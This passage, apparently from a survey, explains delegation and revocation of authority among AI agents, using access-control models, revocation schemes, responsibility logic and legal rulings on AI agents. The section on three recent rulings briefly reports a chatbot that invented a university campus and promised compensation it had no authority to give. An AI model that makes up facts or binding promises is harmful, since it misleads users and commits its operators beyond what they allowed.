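Designers can still prove that a particular system is safe, but if they want a method that always works, they have to restrict what their systems can do. Banning the creation of subjects and objects makes the question decidable, though still PSPACE-complete, like the problems for van der Hoek and colleagues' logic of control. The ban would also exclude any agent that starts subagents. Limiting each command to one operation makes the question decidable too, but then no single command can both create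 a file and record its owner.

Tripunitara and Li found an error in the 1976 proof about those one-operation systems. Harrison and colleagues had assumed that deletions could be ignored, but under their definition, deleting a right and then restoring it to the same cell counts as a leak. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof and suggested a definition that compares each cell with the starting table instead. They showed that the general question is still undecidable under the new definition, even for one particular subject and object.

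Attenuation helps make the safety question decidable. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes a class of systems where the question is decidable. In these systems, a child never has more rights than its parent, and types of subject cannot create one another in a cycle. If purchasing agents can start research agents, for example, research agents cannot start purchasing agents, either directly or through their descendants. Many current AI agents can start general-purpose subagents, so their designers would have to introduce such types deliberately.

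The take-grant model makes the question easy by fixing the commands. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, published a fast method for it. The model is a graph in which an arrow from x to y lists x's rights over y. There are four rules:

- Take: if x has the take right over y, x can copy any right that y has over something else.
- Grant: if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has over something else.
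- Create: x can create a new subject or object and give itself any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up its own rights over something.

If everything in the graph is a subject and all of them cooperate, x can obtain a right exactly when someone has it and a path of take or grant arrows connects the two. The direction of the arrows doesn't matter, which is surprising. Suppose Q has the grant right over S, and Leo has given S the right to change bank details. S has no arrow to Q, but Q can still get the right:

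1. Q creates an object, M, with take and grant rights over it.
2. Q gives S the grant right over M.
3. S gives M the right to change bank details.
4. Q takes that right from M.

P can get the right from Q by the same steps and then grant it to R. Every other agent in the chain now has the right that Leo gave to the last one, although Mara gave it to none of them.

Creating new subjects does not make the question harder, because a new subject starts out connected only to its creator. It can relay rights within a connected part of the graph, but the four rules never join parts that were not already connected by take or grant arrows. When passive objects lie between the subjects, rights can pass only along certain patterns of arrows, but the time needed to check for these patterns still grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

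Snyder (1980) shows in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that even if the original holders of a right refuse to grant it, someone else can steal it by obtaining the take right over one of them. One of his proofs uses much the same trick as SPKI's second key. A subject that has the right, and so may not grant it, creates a new subject. The new subject takes the right from another holder and passes it on, which is allowed because it did not have the right at the start.

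The model leaves out much of what Mara cares about. It cannot represent amounts or prohibited combinations. An agent with the grant right over another can also pass on any right it has, so if P has that grant right, Mara cannot let P order without letting it share the permission to order. Even if the test shows that R could obtain a right, R might never get it, because the agents might not cooperate or another control might stop them.

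The test is also limited to rights. Bishop adds rules for the flow of information, under which R can learn what is in a contract if Q can read the contract and write to a folder that R reads. R never acquires the right to read the contract, so a test that checks only for leaked rights would miss this leak.

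## What a revocation does to grants further down

P withdraws its grant to Q, and Q can no longer place orders. What should happen to S depends partly on why P withdrew the grant.

Q may lose its authority because the company has moved it from ordering to checking invoices. Q did nothing wrong, its choice of S was reasonable, and S may be in the middle of a week's orders, so S should probably keep its authority. Or Q may lose its authority because P has discovered that it acts on forged emails. One of those emails may have led Q to appoint S, so S should probably lose its authority too, at least until somebody has checked it. Both revocations begin with the same act, so a system can't determine from that act alone what to do about S.

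### As if the grant had never happened

In System R, a database that IBM was developing in the 1970s, whoever created a table could grant other users the right to read or change it, and decide whether they could pass that right on. In *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, Griffiths and Wade (1976) required that revoking a grant leave the records exactly as they would be if that grant had never been made and everyone had still attempted all the others in the same order.

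If Mara revokes P's permission under this standard, P is treated as never having had it, so P's grant to Q fails. Q's grant to S then fails for the same reason. This is called recursive, or cascading, revocation. S keeps the permission it has from Leo, which never depended on Mara.

The system has to work out which grants still have support. A tempting shortcut is to stop the cascade at any agent that still has another grant, but this goes wrong when agents grant to each other:

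- At time 5, Mara grants the permission to P.
- At time 10, P grants it to Q.
- At time 15, Q grants it back to P.
- At time 20, P grants it to R.

Mara revokes P's permission at time 25. Under the shortcut, P and Q still hold grants from each other, so both keep the permission, and so does R. Any two agents could make themselves immune to revocation by exchanging grants.

Griffiths and Wade's algorithm prevents this by comparing times. When an agent loses a grant, the system finds the earliest remaining grant that lets the agent delegate, and deletes every grant the agent made before that time. It then does the same for each agent that lost a grant as a result:

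1. P's earliest remaining grant is Q's, from time 15. P granted the permission to Q at time 10, so the system deletes that grant. P's grant to R dates from time 20 and survives for now.
2. Q has nothing left, so the system deletes its grant to P.
3. P now has nothing left either, so the system deletes its grant to R.

The method works because agents can pass on only what they already have, so each grant in a genuine chain from a source is later than the one before it. A circle of grants can't meet this condition, because the times can't keep increasing all the way round.

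The original algorithm could wrongly deny someone a permission because it stored only the earlier time if one user granted another the same permission twice. Say Mara grants the permission to P at time 5, P grants it to Q at 10, Leo grants it to P at 20, and P grants it to Q again at 30. When Mara revokes her grant, the earliest remaining grant to P dates from time 20, so the system deletes the only grant it has recorded from P to Q, the one from time 10. But P's second grant to Q would have been valid even without Mara's grant, since P had Leo's permission by then. Fagin (1978) identified this flaw in *On an Authorization Mechanism* and gave a corrected version that stores each repeated grant with its own time, along with a proof of correctness.

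Even a correct algorithm can surprise the person revoking. Mara may have given P the permission so that P could pass it to Q. If Leo had also granted it to P before P's grant to Q, Q keeps it after Mara's revocation. Mara could not have predicted this because she can't see the other grants P has received. Griffiths and Wade therefore let users label a grant. If P passes the permission on under Mara's label, her revocation removes it from Q regardless of what other grants P has received.

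Labels make revocation reach further, which doesn't help when Q has only changed jobs. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, describe an employee whose promotion changes which permissions the job requires. A cascading revocation deletes every grant the employee made and every grant that depended on those, all of which someone must then reissue. It also invalidates application programs that relied on the deleted grants. Bertino and colleagues proposed adding a non-cascading revocation and letting the user choose between the two.

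### Three choices

Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified revocation schemes by three choices, largely on the basis of what databases already offered:

- Propagation is the choice between a local revocation, which affects only the delegate, and a global one, which also affects agents that received their authority through the delegate.
- Dominance concerns other delegators who granted the same permission to the same delegate. A weak revocation leaves their grants alone. A strong one removes those whose delegators themselves depend on the revoker.
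- Resilience is the choice between deleting a grant and issuing a negative authorization, a recorded prohibition that overrides grants. After a deletion, another delegator can grant the permission again the next day. A prohibition blocks later grants too, until someone lifts it.

With two options for each choice, there are eight schemes. Prohibitions can also suspend grants temporarily. In Bertino and colleagues' model, a prohibition blocks a user's existing grants without deleting them, so the grants work again as soon as someone removes the prohibition. P could suspend Q this way while checking whether the emails were forged. But a prohibition is resilient only if the system gives it precedence over grants, and Hagström and colleagues did not settle whether it should.

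### Withdrawing P's grant to Q

*The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation* (Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum, 2019) sets out the steps of each scheme. For the purchasing case, we assume that every grant lets its recipient delegate, and that P deletes its grant to Q instead of issuing a prohibition.

In a weak local delete, the system removes P's grant to Q. Q can no longer support its grant to S, so the system removes that too and replaces it with a grant from P to S. A weak global delete removes the same two grants but issues no replacement, which leaves S with only Leo's grant.

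The strong schemes give the same results as the weak ones here, because only P had granted anything to Q. They would differ if R had also granted Q the permission. R's authority comes from P, so a strong revocation by P would remove R's grant to Q, while a weak one would leave it in place. Mara, Leo, P and R keep their authority throughout.

| Scheme | Q in the original case | S's remaining grants | Q if R had also granted to it | S's remaining grants |
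|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak local | Loses permission | P's new grant and Leo's | Keeps permission | Q's and Leo's |
| Weak global | Loses permission | Leo's | Keeps permission | Q's and Leo's |
| Strong local | Loses permission | P's new grant and Leo's | Loses permission | P's new grant and Leo's |
| Strong global | Loses permission | Leo's | Loses permission | Leo's |

S can still order in every row, so checking only whether S has permission would miss the difference. The difference appears when Leo later withdraws his grant too. In the original case, S can then no longer order after a global delete, but after a local delete it can still order under P's new grant, even though P may never have chosen S.

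*Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes* (Aucher, Barker and colleagues, 2011) defines the weak local delete slightly differently, with P issuing a replacement only if S would otherwise have no permission. Because S has Leo's grant, P issues nothing new, and S then depends entirely on Leo. Two systems that both offer a weak local delete could therefore treat S differently.

With the specification by Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum, a user can also start from the desired result, without knowing the names of the schemes. P can state that Q should lose its permission and that S should be unaffected, and the software finds which actions would produce this outcome.

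### Letting trust decide

A local scheme suits the job change, and a global one suits the discovery about the emails. Dominance is harder to choose because it depends on what P thinks of the other delegators. Aucher and colleagues suggest a weak global delete when P no longer trusts Q but still trusts other delegators to judge Q for themselves.

They also built a version in which the revoker's opinions determine the result. The formula

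Bₚ t(Q, order)

means that P believes Q is trustworthy with orders. If P still trusts Q, as after a job change, the revocation program has three parts:

1. It removes P's grant to Q.
2. It removes grants to Q from other delegators who depend on P, if P believes that they are not trustworthy.
3. It removes the grants Q can no longer support, and gives the recipients replacements from P if they have no other source and P trusts them.

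An agent that P has no opinion about gets no replacement grant. This default is cautious, but it could stop a lot of legitimate work, since P may have no information about the agents Q appointed.

Trust can also matter when an agent tries to use its permission. In another part of their model, a verifier accepts a delegation chain only if it trusts every member of the chain. If the company's ordering system stopped trusting Q, it would refuse S's chain through Q even though no one had revoked anything, but it would still accept the chain from Leo. Another verifier that trusted Q could accept both.

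In 2015, Marcos Cramer and colleagues developed Trust Delegation Logic, which represents people's reasons for delegating and revoking and uses them to characterise every revocation scheme. In *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, Cramer and Casini (2017) call that logic highly complex and say its many design choices make it unclear whether the logic captures what people expect. They propose simpler tests instead, which they developed after finding faults in the definitions by Hagström and colleagues.

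### When the order of events matters

The main fault concerns timing. In Cramer and Casini's example, retold here with the names from the purchasing case, Mara first grants the permission directly to both P and R. P is about to grant it to R as well, and Mara is about to revoke P's permission with a strong global delete.

If Mara acts first, P loses its permission and can't make the grant to R. R still has Mara's grant and can order.

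If P acts first, R has two grants when the revocation begins. The system removes Mara's grant to P. Because the revocation is global, it then removes P's grant to R. Because the revocation is also strong, and R has just lost a grant, the system looks for other grants to R from delegators who depend on Mara. Mara counts as dependent on herself, so the system deletes her grant to R too, and R can no longer order.

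R has lost its permission because P granted it a permission it already had. Strong and weak revocations are supposed to differ only when someone else has also granted the permission to the target. Only Mara had granted anything to P, so the two should have had the same effect here, but a weak global delete would have left R with Mara's grant, whoever acted first.

This oddity is also a security problem. If P learned that Mara was about to revoke its permission, it could first grant the permission to every other agent she had appointed, and her revocation would then disable all of them.

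A second timing fault involves a prohibition. Mara has granted the permission to P, P to Q, and Q to S, without Leo's involvement this time. P plans to delete its grant to Q, while Mara plans a strong local revocation of Q by prohibition. If P acts first, S loses its permission along with Q. If Mara acts first, the system preserves S's permission by giving S a grant directly from her, which survives P's later deletion. A deletion is supposed to leave no trace of the deleted grant, but in this order S keeps a permission it has only because P made the grant to Q.

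Two more faults concern prohibitions in general:

- A weak resilient revocation contradicts itself. A weak revocation leaves other delegators' grants alone, while a resilient one is supposed to override them.
- Hagström and colleagues do not let a revocation deactivate a prohibition, because no revocation should give anyone more authority. But they let users delete prohibitions, which can have exactly that effect.

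A strong deletion can also remain in effect after the agent that made it loses the authority to do so. Suppose Mara appoints P and lets R carry out strong revocations, and R deletes P's grant. If Mara later decides she can't trust R with this power and withdraws it, P still can't order, because the deletion left no grant to restore. Cramer and Casini therefore use a prohibition for every strong revocation, which lapses when its issuer loses the power to issue it.

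### Four postulates

Cramer and Casini turned these objections into four postulates, conditions that any set of revocation schemes should satisfy:

- Locality: a local revocation changes nobody's access except the target's.
- Resilience Indifference: if a revocation is the last thing that has happened, it makes no difference whether it is resilient. Resilience matters only once somebody makes a later grant.
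- Access from Revocation: a revocation never gives anyone more access, unless it withdraws someone's power to make strong revocations.
- Timing Indifference: swapping two consecutive actions changes nothing unless the meaning of the schemes gives a reason why it should.

The last postulate needs the most detail. The order of two grants never matters. The order of a grant and a revocation of Q depends on the scheme:

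| Revocation of Q | Grants whose timing can matter |
|---|---|
| Global and resilient | None |
| Global and non-resilient | Grants to Q |
| Local and resilient | Grants by Q |
| Local and non-resilient | Grants to or by Q |

After a non-resilient revocation, somebody can appoint Q again, so it matters whether a grant to Q came before or after the revocation. A local revocation preserves the grants Q has already made, but not the ones Q attempts later. In the main timing example, the revocation of P was global and non-resilient, so only the timing of grants to P should have mattered, not the timing of P's grant to R.

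No earlier framework passed all four tests:

| Framework | Locality | Resilience Indifference | Access from Revocation | Timing Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagström and colleagues, grants override prohibitions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hagström and colleagues, prohibitions override grants | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cramer's 2015 framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for global revocations |
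| DPR, by Cramer and Casini | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 2015 result supports using simple tests, because the complex logic of trust had not revealed the timing fault in its local revocations.

DPR repairs local revocation with a placeholder that Cramer and Casini call a bridge. When Mara makes a strong local revocation of Q, a bridge takes Q's place in the chain. The system copies two grants, P's to Q and Q's to S, so the chain now runs from P through the bridge to S. The bridge can't make grants or place orders. If P then withdraws its grant to Q, it also withdraws the copy of that grant, and S loses its permission as it would have if P had acted before Mara.

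The system also has to track which grants came after a non-resilient prohibition, because those grants should take effect. DPR marks each one with a shield against that prohibition. Earlier versions used timestamps, but shields record only the part of the timing that affects access.

DPR supports ten schemes because it adds a stronger form of dominance and leaves out the contradictory weak resilient schemes. In the stronger form, a revocation overrides grants from every other delegator, including independent ones. Someone with this power could stop S from ordering despite Leo's grant, but only by revoking S's authority directly. Revoking Q's authority would leave S with Leo's grant.

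The postulates require only that a revocation scheme consistently behave as described. They don't determine whether S should keep its permission after a particular incident, so they don't completely define good revocation.

### Agents that revoke each other

Strong revocations also create a puzzle when two agents revoke each other's permission. Mara appoints Q and R and lets each revoke the other's permission. Both grant the permission to S, which this time has no grant from Leo, and then Q and R revoke each other's permission. A revocation works only if the agent making it has authority. If Q has authority, R does not, so R's revocation fails and Q keeps its authority. The same argument applies to R. Because their positions are symmetrical, Q and R should either both keep authority or both lose it, but the rule allows neither outcome.

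Cramer's 2015 framework avoided the puzzle by banning the grants and revocations that produce it. *Distributed Autoepistemic Logic* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to handle the puzzle when it arises. Autoepistemic logic was designed for an agent that reasons about its own knowledge. It treats anything the agent's theory does not imply as unknown to the agent. The distributed version has many agents and replaces private knowledge with public statements. The formula K_Q φ means that Q has made statements that imply φ.

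Mara, as the source of authority, has a rule for deciding who can order. With M for Mara, it is:

(∃k (K_M access(k) ∧ K_k grant(j)) ∧ ¬∃i (K_M access(i) ∧ K_i revoke(j))) ⇒ access(j)

Agent j has access if some agent with access has granted it to j and no agent with access has revoked it.

When such a rule refers to its own results, its implications can be worked out in several ways. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues recommend the well-founded semantics, under which a conclusion is accepted only if it can be reached without circular reasoning. Mara has access because she is the source. Q's access depends on R's, and R's depends on Q's, so both remain undecided, as does S's, which depends on theirs. The system treats "undecided" as "no" when an agent asks to order, so none of the three can order until Mara settles the dispute.

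Refusing S is debatable, because other semantics give two consistent solutions, one in which only Q wins and one in which only R wins, and S has access in both. But Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues want a system to be able to trace where an agent's authority came from, and here it could not determine whether S was acting under Q's grant or R's. Refusing S seems right for purchases, since Q and R might have separate budgets, but it also lets a conflict between two agents stop every agent below them from working.

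Letting the earlier revocation take precedence would avoid the deadlock, but it would violate Timing Indifference if the revocations were global and resilient. It would also favour whichever agent reacted faster, and reaction speed is a poor way to tell which of two AI agents has been hijacked.

The well-founded semantics also prevents an agent from appointing itself. Suppose Mara grants the permission to Q, and an outside agent, V, grants it to itself and then revokes Q's. V's only support is its own grant, so V has no access, its revocation has no effect, and Q can still order. The Kripke-Kleene semantics leaves the access of both Q and V undecided, so an outsider could block Q by making two statements. Rejecting circular support has the same effect here as Griffiths and Wade's timestamps did when P and Q exchanged grants.

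To apply Mara's rule, a system has to know that nobody with access has revoked the permission. No collection of certificates can prove this, though a single certificate can prove that somebody granted the permission. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues suggest either a central server that stores every statement or agents that answer honestly when asked what they have revoked.

### What's done is done

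Under all these schemes, the system keeps checking whether each delegator still has authority. Under a "what's done is done" rule, it checks only whether the delegator had authority when it made the grant, so Q's later loss of authority does not affect S. The calculus of authority certificates can express this rule because it records when each certificate was issued.

S can go on ordering under either a local revocation or the "what's done is done" rule, but the records differ. A local delete gives S a new grant from P, which can make it look as though P chose S. Under the "what's done is done" rule, Q's original grant stays in place, so the records still show that Q appointed S.

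*Context Dependent Revocation in Delegated XACML* (Rissanen and Seitz, 2008) applies the rule to XACML, a standard language for access policies. Administrators can issue policies because they have certain attributes, such as membership of the printer administrators' group. The system checks those attributes as they were when the policy was issued, so the policy stays valid after the administrator leaves the group. Revoking a policy, however, also removes everything that depended on it. An organisation can therefore remove an administrator's attribute after a job change without affecting existing policies, and revoke those policies if it no longer trusts the administrator.

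Their model also changes who can revoke. In System R, only the user who made a grant could revoke it directly. Rissanen and Seitz let any current administrator revoke a policy they could have issued themselves, while a former administrator can't revoke even the policies they issued. This helps when the original delegator is gone. If the company had shut P down, for instance, another manager with the right attribute could revoke Q's permission without also cutting off R.

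A revocation can also apply to only part of a policy. In one example, a single policy covers a printer and a web page, each controlled by a different group of administrators. If a printer administrator revokes the policy, it stops working for the printer but not for the web page.

Rissanen and Seitz also consider letting administrators revoke policies that they could have supported only indirectly, further up the chain. They show that this makes checking a request NP-complete, and expect that systems would probably leave it out. UCAN, a specification for delegation between computer systems, allows a similar kind of revocation. Anyone who issued a delegation in a chain can revoke that delegation or a later one that depends on it. The recipient keeps its access if it can build another valid chain, as S could with Leo's grant. Nobody can retract a mistaken revocation, but the delegator can issue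 a new delegation.

The "what's done is done" rule suits a job change, because Q's earlier grants were sound when it made them. It is riskier after a loss of trust. If Q acted on forged emails for a week before anyone noticed, it still had authority that week, so the rule keeps the grants it made then in force along with the older ones. Someone has to work out when Q became unreliable and revoke the later grants separately, which is possible only if the system recorded who made each grant and when.

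## Who answers for a delegated act, and whether software can hold authority

Revoking Q's permission does not cancel the orders S has already placed. Suppose S has ordered forty desks that nobody wanted, and the supplier is asking for payment. S acted on Q's instructions, and Q acted on P's. The company needs to know who is responsible for the order and whether a program can be responsible for anything.

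### Acting through another

Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, describe how responsibility passes along such a chain. Their logic has two operators, which they write as S and T. Because S is also an agent in the purchasing case, the operators have longer names here:

- state(x, A) means that agent x is responsible for achieving the state of affairs A, such as the office having paper.
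- act(x, α) means that agent x is responsible for the performance of the action α, such as sending an order.

An agent x instructed to keep the office in paper can choose how to do it. An instruction to send an order form specifies the action but does not guarantee that any paper will arrive. In both cases, x may get another agent to do the work. Both operators also require success, so state(x, A) implies that A is true.

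If P has authority over Q and tells it to place an order, Q is obliged to P to get the order placed. Placing the order by accident does not meet this obligation, because Norman and Reed require Q to keep a plan for carrying out the instruction and to act on that plan. If Q does so, P is responsible for the fact that Q is responsible for the order, written state(P, act(Q, order)).

An old legal maxim holds that whoever acts through another has acted himself. The logician Brian Chellas turned it into an axiom, and Norman and Reed give a version for states and a version for actions:

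state(x, state(y, A)) → state(x, A)

state(x, act(y, α)) → act(x, α)

Suppose P told Q to have S place the order, and Q did. P's responsibility for what S did then follows from two uses of the axiom:

1. state(P, state(Q, act(S, order))) describes what happened.
2. state(P, act(S, order)) follows by the version for states, with "S is responsible for the order" as the state of affairs.
3. act(P, order) follows by the version for actions.

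Q and S are responsible too. Because the operators require success, line 1 implies state(Q, act(S, order)), which makes Q responsible for the order under the version for actions. Line 1 also implies act(S, order), which makes S responsible. Each delegation adds a responsible agent without relieving the others, although Norman and Reed call this a transfer of responsibility.

The derivation depends on line 1, which is true only if P brought it about that Q used S. If P only told Q to get the order placed, and Q chose S by itself, the facts are state(P, act(Q, order)) and state(Q, act(S, order)). Applying the axiom once still makes P responsible for the order, but nothing makes P responsible for the choice of S.

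P can also tell Q not to delegate. Norman and Reed cannot simply prohibit an action called "delegate", because agents delegate in many ways, including commands, requests and indirect remarks. They add a condition to the instruction that state(Q, act(z, order)) must be false for every other agent z. The condition covers only what Q brings about, so Q does not breach it if S places the order on Leo's instructions.

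### Whether anyone can make another agent choose

Belnap and Perloff's rival logic of agency rules out the axiom's starting point. In their theory, P sees to something only if P's choice guarantees it. They also assume that every combination of choices open to different agents could happen.

By assumption, Q can choose to refuse no matter what P chooses, so no choice by P can guarantee that Q chooses to order. "P sees to it that Q sees to it that the order goes out" is therefore false whenever P and Q are different agents, a result that Norman and Reed credit to Chellas.

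This is a good objection to the idea that delegators control their delegates, but it is less damaging to an account of responsibility, since a manager can answer for what a clerk did on instruction even though the clerk could have refused. Belnap and Perloff's picture suits AI agents in one respect. The same instruction can lead a model to do different things on different occasions, so P's instruction guarantees very little about Q. But if responsibility required a guarantee, P could avoid responsibility just by using an unpredictable subagent.

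### Responsibility for what might happen

Mara did not tell anyone to order desks. She gave P a permission and a power, which made it possible for somebody further down to order them. Norman and Reed represent this with an operator F, meaning "at some point in a possible future", and consider two ways of extending the axiom:

- Weaker: state(x, F state(y, A)) → state(x, F A)
- Stronger: state(x, F state(y, A)) → F state(x, A)

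Their example is a consultant who releases a patient from a psychiatric ward. The patient goes home and murders his family. They suppose the murders were possible exactly because he could go home. Under the weaker axiom, the consultant is responsible for making the murders possible, which could amount to negligence if the consultant knew of the danger. Under the stronger axiom, the consultant could be responsible for the murders themselves. Norman and Reed reject the stronger axiom for many social systems and do not think legal systems generally accept it.

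Under the weaker axiom, Mara is responsible for making unwanted orders possible, and how much blame she deserves depends on what she knew about P. If she had told P to buy the desks, she would be responsible for the purchase itself. Instructions to AI agents often fall between making an act possible and ordering it. "Keep the office supplied", for example, is an instruction to act, but it leaves the agent to decide what the office needs.

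The logic does not cover side effects. If the forty desks block a fire exit and somebody gets hurt, act(P, order) does not make P responsible for the injury. Norman and Reed deliberately leave the link between an act and its side effects to a separate model of causes. They point out that air crash investigators need to know how design, testing and maintenance affect an aircraft before they can blame anyone involved.

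### Instructions to a group

P might tell Q and R that one of them must restock the paper. The simplest translation is a choice between two responsibilities:

state(Q, paper) ∨ state(R, paper)

If neither agent restocks the paper, this formula is false, but it does not show which of them failed. Each could reply that the job was the other's. Norman and Reed therefore make every member responsible for somebody's doing it:

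state(Q, state(Q, paper) ∨ state(R, paper)) ∧ state(R, state(Q, paper) ∨ state(R, paper))

Now both agents have failed if there is no paper, so each has a reason to find out what the other is doing.

An instruction that everyone must follow has a similar weakness. In Norman and Reed's example, Alice and John both have to complete their timesheets. If each is responsible only for their own, Alice is not responsible when John fails to complete his. A stronger definition makes each of them responsible for the other's timesheet as well.

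A general definition covers both kinds of instruction by setting a minimum team size. If at least two of Q, R and S must attend a meeting, all three are responsible for seeing that some pair attends. If S drops out, Q and R can work out that they both have to go.

The definition sets a minimum but no maximum for how many agents act. If Q and R each ordered the paper, both would satisfy the instruction, and the company would have twice as much as it needed. Norman and Reed recognise that some instructions call for exactly one agent to act, but they leave the coordination this requires to other research.

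### Two views of a program's power

Norman and Reed's formulas apply equally to people and programs. A program can be responsible in their sense even though nobody can sue it, so the logic does not settle whether P ever had authority of its own.

On the institutional view, anything can hold a power if a counts-as rule recognises its acts. The company's ordering system accepts a signed message from P as a grant, and the message changes what Q may do. P therefore has a power in that system, whether or not it understands the grant and whether or not a court would treat it as a person.

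On the instrument view, P is a tool, like a more complicated pen. Mara can sign a contract with a pen, but the pen has no power to sign one itself. Each of P's acts therefore counts as an act of whoever uses it. This view has a practical advantage, since it makes a person or company with money answerable for paying for the desks.

The institutional view may seem to include too much. A traffic light changes what drivers may do when it turns red, but few people would say that it has authority over them. Defenders of the view can accept that the light holds a power, because holding a power in their sense requires very little. The description is more useful for P, because Mara can forbid P to use a power that it has, and she can withdraw P's power while leaving R's in place. Both are hard to describe if P is compared to a pen, because nobody gives a pen instructions that it might break.

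### What the law recognises

In American agency law, the *Restatement* treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and holds that they cannot be principals or agents. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that the *Restatement* limits this position to "at present" and cites a single article in support, omitting earlier opposing scholarship.

Legal scholars disagree about whether to change the rule. According to Kolt, supporters of a change argue that agency law already deals with agents who use discretion and depart from instructions. Opponents reply that a principal is generally not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, so if software counted as an agent, a company might escape liability precisely when the software did something unexpected. Under one compromise, the case for applying agency law would grow stronger as systems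 become more autonomous.

Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong with AI agents, though he does not argue that they are legal agents: the agent knows things its principal does not, it has to interpret vague instructions, it may serve someone else's interests, and it may appoint other agents. For example, a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform has not told it which goods to sell or which methods to avoid. The law expects a human agent to infer reasonable limits, and sometimes to ask the principal.

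The usual remedies may work badly on software. Kolt doubts that pay or penalties would change how an AI agent pursues a goal, and people may be unable to monitor agents that act very fast and in large numbers. Delegation also raises questions that agency law does not fully answer, such as whether S should report a problem only to Q, which appointed it, or also to Mara. If S reports only to Q, Mara may never learn that Q ignored the warning.

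Other researchers borrow from agency law without giving software legal status. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) treats the law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes using it in training models. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review, reports a proposal that goes further and would amend agency law so that programs can be agents. The review also objects that this debate relies on the common law and neglects civil, religious and customary law.

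Many legal systems have followed the instrument view in their legislation on electronic contracts. More than 90 states have enacted the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce. According to UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for trade law, that law assumes that a party to the contract programs or operates the system, or has someone do so on its behalf. UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting also allows for systems that outside firms run. It is a template, so it binds nobody until a state enacts it.

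Under UNCITRAL's new model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what the system did. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they don't, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide explains that automated systems are tools with no will or legal personality of their own.

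Suppose S orders 4,000 desks for an office of twelve people. Under an optional article, the supplier cannot rely on the order if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the company did not expect it. A supplier with no reason to be suspicious can therefore still demand payment. German law similarly protects the shop in Dong and Roy's €600 purchase, although the buyer there was a human agent.

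### Three recent rulings

An American case depended on whether an AI agent was acting for itself, its developer or its user. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon sued under laws against unauthorised access to computers, and in March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to stop. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, the court distinguished the customer's consent from Amazon's authorisation, and held that Perplexity lost its right of access when Amazon revoked it.

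The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed this decision in August. It called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), and found that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. The district court had treated Perplexity as a separate party that needed its own permission. If the customer is only using a tool, there is no separate party, and the customer's own access is enough.

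The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction rather than a final judgment, and it addressed only the meaning of "access" in particular statutes. The court relied partly on the fact that the screen information passed through the customer's device, so the result might differ for an agent that logs in from its developer's servers.

In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for misleading claims by the chatbot on its website. The court rejected the practice's argument that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the decision with a Canadian one from 2024 and concludes that judges are treating a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website.

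A Chinese user, Liang, had less success. A chatbot invented a university campus and promised Liang compensation if the information was wrong. It also suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which Liang did. According to Sixth Tone, a news site, the court ruled that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise by itself, and that the developer had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that neither side appealed the January 2026 judgment.

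The German and Chinese courts both declined to treat software as a separate legal party, but only the German defendant had to answer for what its software wrote. The outcomes probably differed because the claims did. A business can be liable for publishing misleading statements however it produces them, but a promise binds it only if some rule makes the words count as the business's own. The Hangzhou court found no such rule.

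The Hangzhou case poses a problem for the instrument view, because if every act of a program belonged to its user, Liang would have promised compensation to himself. To fit the cases, "user" has to mean the developer or nobody in the Hangzhou case, the practice in the German case, and the customer in the American one. The instrument view is therefore incomplete without a definition of who counts as the user.

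The institutional view explains why the chatbot's promise failed, but these courts have not accepted that a program can hold such a power in law. The institutional view and the courts' position are compatible if authority depends on the institution that recognises it. P can have a power in the company's ordering system, where its grants change what Q can do, while the law treats every use of that power as an act of the company.

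### Agents run by different firms

So far, one company has run all the agents. Suppose instead that Mara's company runs P, a procurement firm runs Q, and an online marketplace runs S. P sends Q a request to find desks, Q passes it to S, and S orders forty from a supplier.

Under the instrument view, several parties could now count as S's user. The test in UNCITRAL's guide is who has the strongest link to the action, based on factors including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The marketplace deployed S and controls it, but Mara's company was supposed to benefit. If a court chose Mara's company, it would have to pay for something done by a program it had never heard of.

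Treating each firm as the user of its own agent is more sensible. The chain of programs then becomes a chain of firms, to which agency law can apply. The marketplace is a company, and therefore a legal person, so it can be a legal subagent even though Q cannot. A court would then consider whether Mara's company had let the procurement firm appoint someone else, just as the court in Maryland considered whether Trimble could rely on Crain. UNCITRAL's model law is compatible with this approach, since it does not replace agency law and recognizes that one person may use a system on behalf of another.

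This works well if the firms have contracts that match the handovers between their agents. It becomes harder if Q finds S in a public directory and nobody at either firm knows about the deal. Under the model law, the lack of human review would not by itself invalidate a contract between the firms. But a court would have to work out from the programs' messages whether the marketplace was acting for Mara's company, acting for the procurement firm, or simply selling a service.

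On the institutional view, each link depends on the rules of the system that receives it. The company's system may recognise P's grant to Q, while the supplier's system has no rule about either agent. The supplier could check every link back to Mara, or it could accept S's order because it trusts the marketplace. If it relies on the marketplace, S has the power to order in the supplier's system even if Mara's grant never reached S. The order could then be valid for the supplier while Mara's company denies having authorised it.

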